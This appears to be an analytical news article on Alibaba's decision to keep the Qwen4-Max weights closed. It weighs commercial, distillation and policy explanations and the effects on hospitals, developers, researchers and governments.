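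Alibaba is also reducing its dependence on American chips. Wu told investors the company was already training its next Qwen model on chips from T-Head, its semiconductor subsidiary. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," he said, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. If he is right, a shortage of computing power would be a weaker reason to withhold the weights of future models.

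The dispute over distillation is about whether Chinese laboratories have trained their models on the outputs of American ones. In November, the Business Times described an American crackdown on this practice, along with the chip rules, as a threat to Chinese AI development. Open weights would give an accuser better evidence. For instance, an American company could take private answers from its own model and measure the probability the Chinese model assigns to them. Unusually high probabilities would suggest that the Chinese model had been trained on those answers or very similar ones.

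A company under suspicion might therefore prefer to keep its weights private, even if it had done nothing wrong and only wanted to avoid an argument. There is no public evidence that this influenced Alibaba. Investigators can also run some tests of this kind through an API, by looking for characteristic phrases and shared mistakes in the answers.

Moonshot's behaviour is evidence against both explanations. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. Moonshot therefore had at least as much to fear from Washington as Alibaba did, but it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule took effect.

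### Chinese government policy

Beijing could in principle have asked Alibaba not to publish the weights of a model this capable. A government may worry that foreign rivals will learn from the model, or that criminals will use it. Alibaba is also more exposed to official pressure than a startup, because large state-owned companies are among its cloud customers.

The public record mostly counts against official pressure as the reason. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for support for open-source AI. Moonshot released the weights of a stronger model 12 days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, so a general ban on publishing models of this size can't have been in force unless Moonshot ignored it. Informal advice to one company would leave no trace, so outsiders can't rule it out, but there is no evidence for it. DeepSeek's announcement could be an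 early sign of a change in policy. If Moonshot also withholds the weights of its next large model without a clear commercial reason, official pressure will become a more plausible explanation.

### The likeliest explanation

Alibaba most probably withheld the weights for commercial reasons, above all to give its cloud and applications something that competitors lack. This is an inference from Wu's remarks, the company's revenue targets and the terms of the August licence. Safety concerns may have made the decision easier.

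Withholding the weights also needs less explanation than the open release of Qwen3.8-Max in August, because Alibaba had kept its earlier Max models closed for more than two years. The most likely reason for the August release is pressure from Kimi K3, which had taken the lead among open models a few weeks earlier.

Competition may not fully explain why Alibaba published its weights in August, because the company faced similar pressure in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was again slightly better and again open, but withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. Qwen3.8-Max costs far more per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Qwen4-Max costs slightly less, so Alibaba may have concluded that it could now compete on price without giving the model away. Or it may have learned from the August release that open weights at this size attract few users and little goodwill compared with small models.

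### How other developers handle their best models

| Developer | Most capable models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max is closed | Open weights for Qwen4-35B-A3B |
| Moonshot | Open weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro | |
| DeepSeek | Future releases subject to safety conditions | Open weights for DeepSeek V4 |
| OpenAI and Google | Closed | Some smaller models with open weights |
| Anthropic | Closed | None with open weights |

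Alibaba's policy now resembles those of OpenAI and Google, which sell access to their best models and give away smaller ones. Qwen has more downloads than any other open-weight family in Bloomberg's comparison, so Alibaba can keep most of its reputation for openness without releasing Max's weights.

The contrast with Moonshot is harder to explain. Moonshot published its weights and Alibaba did not, even though Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had argued that a company with its own cloud can better afford to give models away. His argument may overlook how much a startup gains from attention. Moonshot needs developers around the world to try its models, and it had so little capacity in July that it turned subscribers away. Alibaba already has a large cloud business, popular apps and a partnership with Apple, so it gains less from publicity and has more sales to lose.

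Of these companies, only DeepSeek has linked its decision on future weights to stated safety conditions. Outsiders can debate whether those conditions are sensible and check whether DeepSeek follows them. They can't do that with Alibaba, which has given no rule for deciding which models it opens.

### Companies that need to keep data in-house

A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside service can't use Qwen4-Max. People usually reply that the hospital couldn't have afforded the hardware to run such a large model anyway.

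This reply is right about most single organisations but leaves out shared hosting. A national health service could run one copy for all its hospitals, and a group of banks could pay a local company to run one for them. If a cluster serves 200 organisations, only one operator needs the hardware and the skill to use it. With closed weights, that operator would need a special agreement with Alibaba.

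These organisations can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is somewhat stronger, or Qwen3.8-Max, if they don't need image input and their use complies with its licence. For a small office, Qwen4-35B-A3B is much more practical than either. According to 智东西, one developer ran a 4-bit version on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020, at 123 tokens (about 90 English words) a second, far faster than anyone can read.

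The loss is therefore limited mainly to organisations that have enough users to justify a large model and a reason to prefer Qwen4-Max to Kimi, such as its lower running costs.

### Developers who build on Qwen

Most people who adapt Qwen models work with small ones, which account for much of the family's downloads. They care most about which sizes Alibaba will release next. 智东西 reports that many had hoped for a successor to Qwen3.8-27B, which some developers called the king of its class. That model is dense, so it has no router to keep balanced during fine-tuning, but Alibaba released a mixture-of-experts model first.

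Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-27B on ten of Alibaba's twelve benchmarks and, in Artificial Analysis's test, cost about a sixth as much to run, at $0.55 per task. Developers who wanted the 27-billion-parameter size still have to wait, but the open family has clearly improved.

Alibaba is likely to keep releasing small models because it would lose developers to competitors if it stopped. On 21 November, Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup co-founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling 2 Mini, which was similar in size to Qwen3.8-27B and cost a sixth as much per task. Alibaba released its new model less than two weeks later, and it scored five points higher on the Intelligence Index.

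Without open weights, developers lose a strong teacher model for distillation. With the weights and a suitable licence, they could use Qwen4-Max's full output probabilities to train small models for particular jobs, such as reading Portuguese tax forms. Through the API, they get only what Alibaba returns, and they may train on it only as Alibaba's terms allow. They also can't be sure how long Alibaba will keep offering the model in its present form. A company that builds a product on Qwen4-Max would therefore benefit from keeping its own test tasks, so that it can quickly check a new version or a competitor's model.

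### Researchers who inspect models

The August paper and the small model give researchers much of what they need to study the new architecture. Researchers can observe which blocks QSA selects and measure the effect of switching off residual branches or removing the n-gram table. These experiments are cheaper on a 35-billion-parameter model, and many academic groups couldn't afford to run them on Qwen4-Max even if they had the weights.

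But Qwen4-Max has about 69 times as many parameters as the small model, so some findings may not carry over. For example, researchers might find that one residual branch in the small model carries information over long distances, but they couldn't check whether Qwen4-Max has such a branch. Safety researchers also can't use the small model to verify Alibaba's statement about removing cyberattack data, because that statement concerned only Qwen4-Max. Outsiders can test Qwen4-Max through the API, but a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger may never come up in those tests. Inspecting the weights would allow more kinds of search, but it would not guarantee finding the behaviour either.

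Alibaba could address much of this complaint without publishing the weights. It could let selected institutes access them on Alibaba's servers, record what happens inside the model, and report their findings freely. There is no sign so far that it has offered this.

Faisal points out that Alibaba released the open-weight model Qwen4-35B-A3B without its training data or training code. A researcher who wants to know how particular documents influenced a model needs a fully open one, such as Prelude 9B, which the European project OpenEuroLLM released in the same week.

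### Governments worried about misuse or dependence

Closed weights suit a government mainly worried about misuse, because Alibaba can cut off abusers. This protection depends on Alibaba's willingness to act, and foreign authorities may find it hard to get records from a Chinese company. Cutting off abusers also has limited value while they can download a comparable model.

A government that fears dependence, by contrast, wants the weights. With them, a ministry could run Qwen4-Max on its own computers, block all outgoing connections and continue using the model after a political dispute. To use the API, it has to send its data to a company subject to Chinese law, which obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Alibaba, Beijing or Washington could also interrupt the service.

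The new American chip rule may affect the data centres outside mainland China that run Alibaba's international service. If Alibaba can't get enough licensed chips abroad, foreign customers could face higher prices or longer waits for Qwen4-Max. The rule would not obviously restrict companies outside China that host Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own chips for non-Chinese customers in the same way.

Alibaba's best answer to these governments is that they can run Qwen4-35B-A3B instead of Qwen4-Max, under a licence that the company can't revoke for existing copies as long as users follow its terms. That is a good answer for translation, document search and much routine programming. It is less satisfying for a country that wants a model near the frontier under its own control, because that country now depends on Moonshot or another developer continuing to release the weights of its best models.
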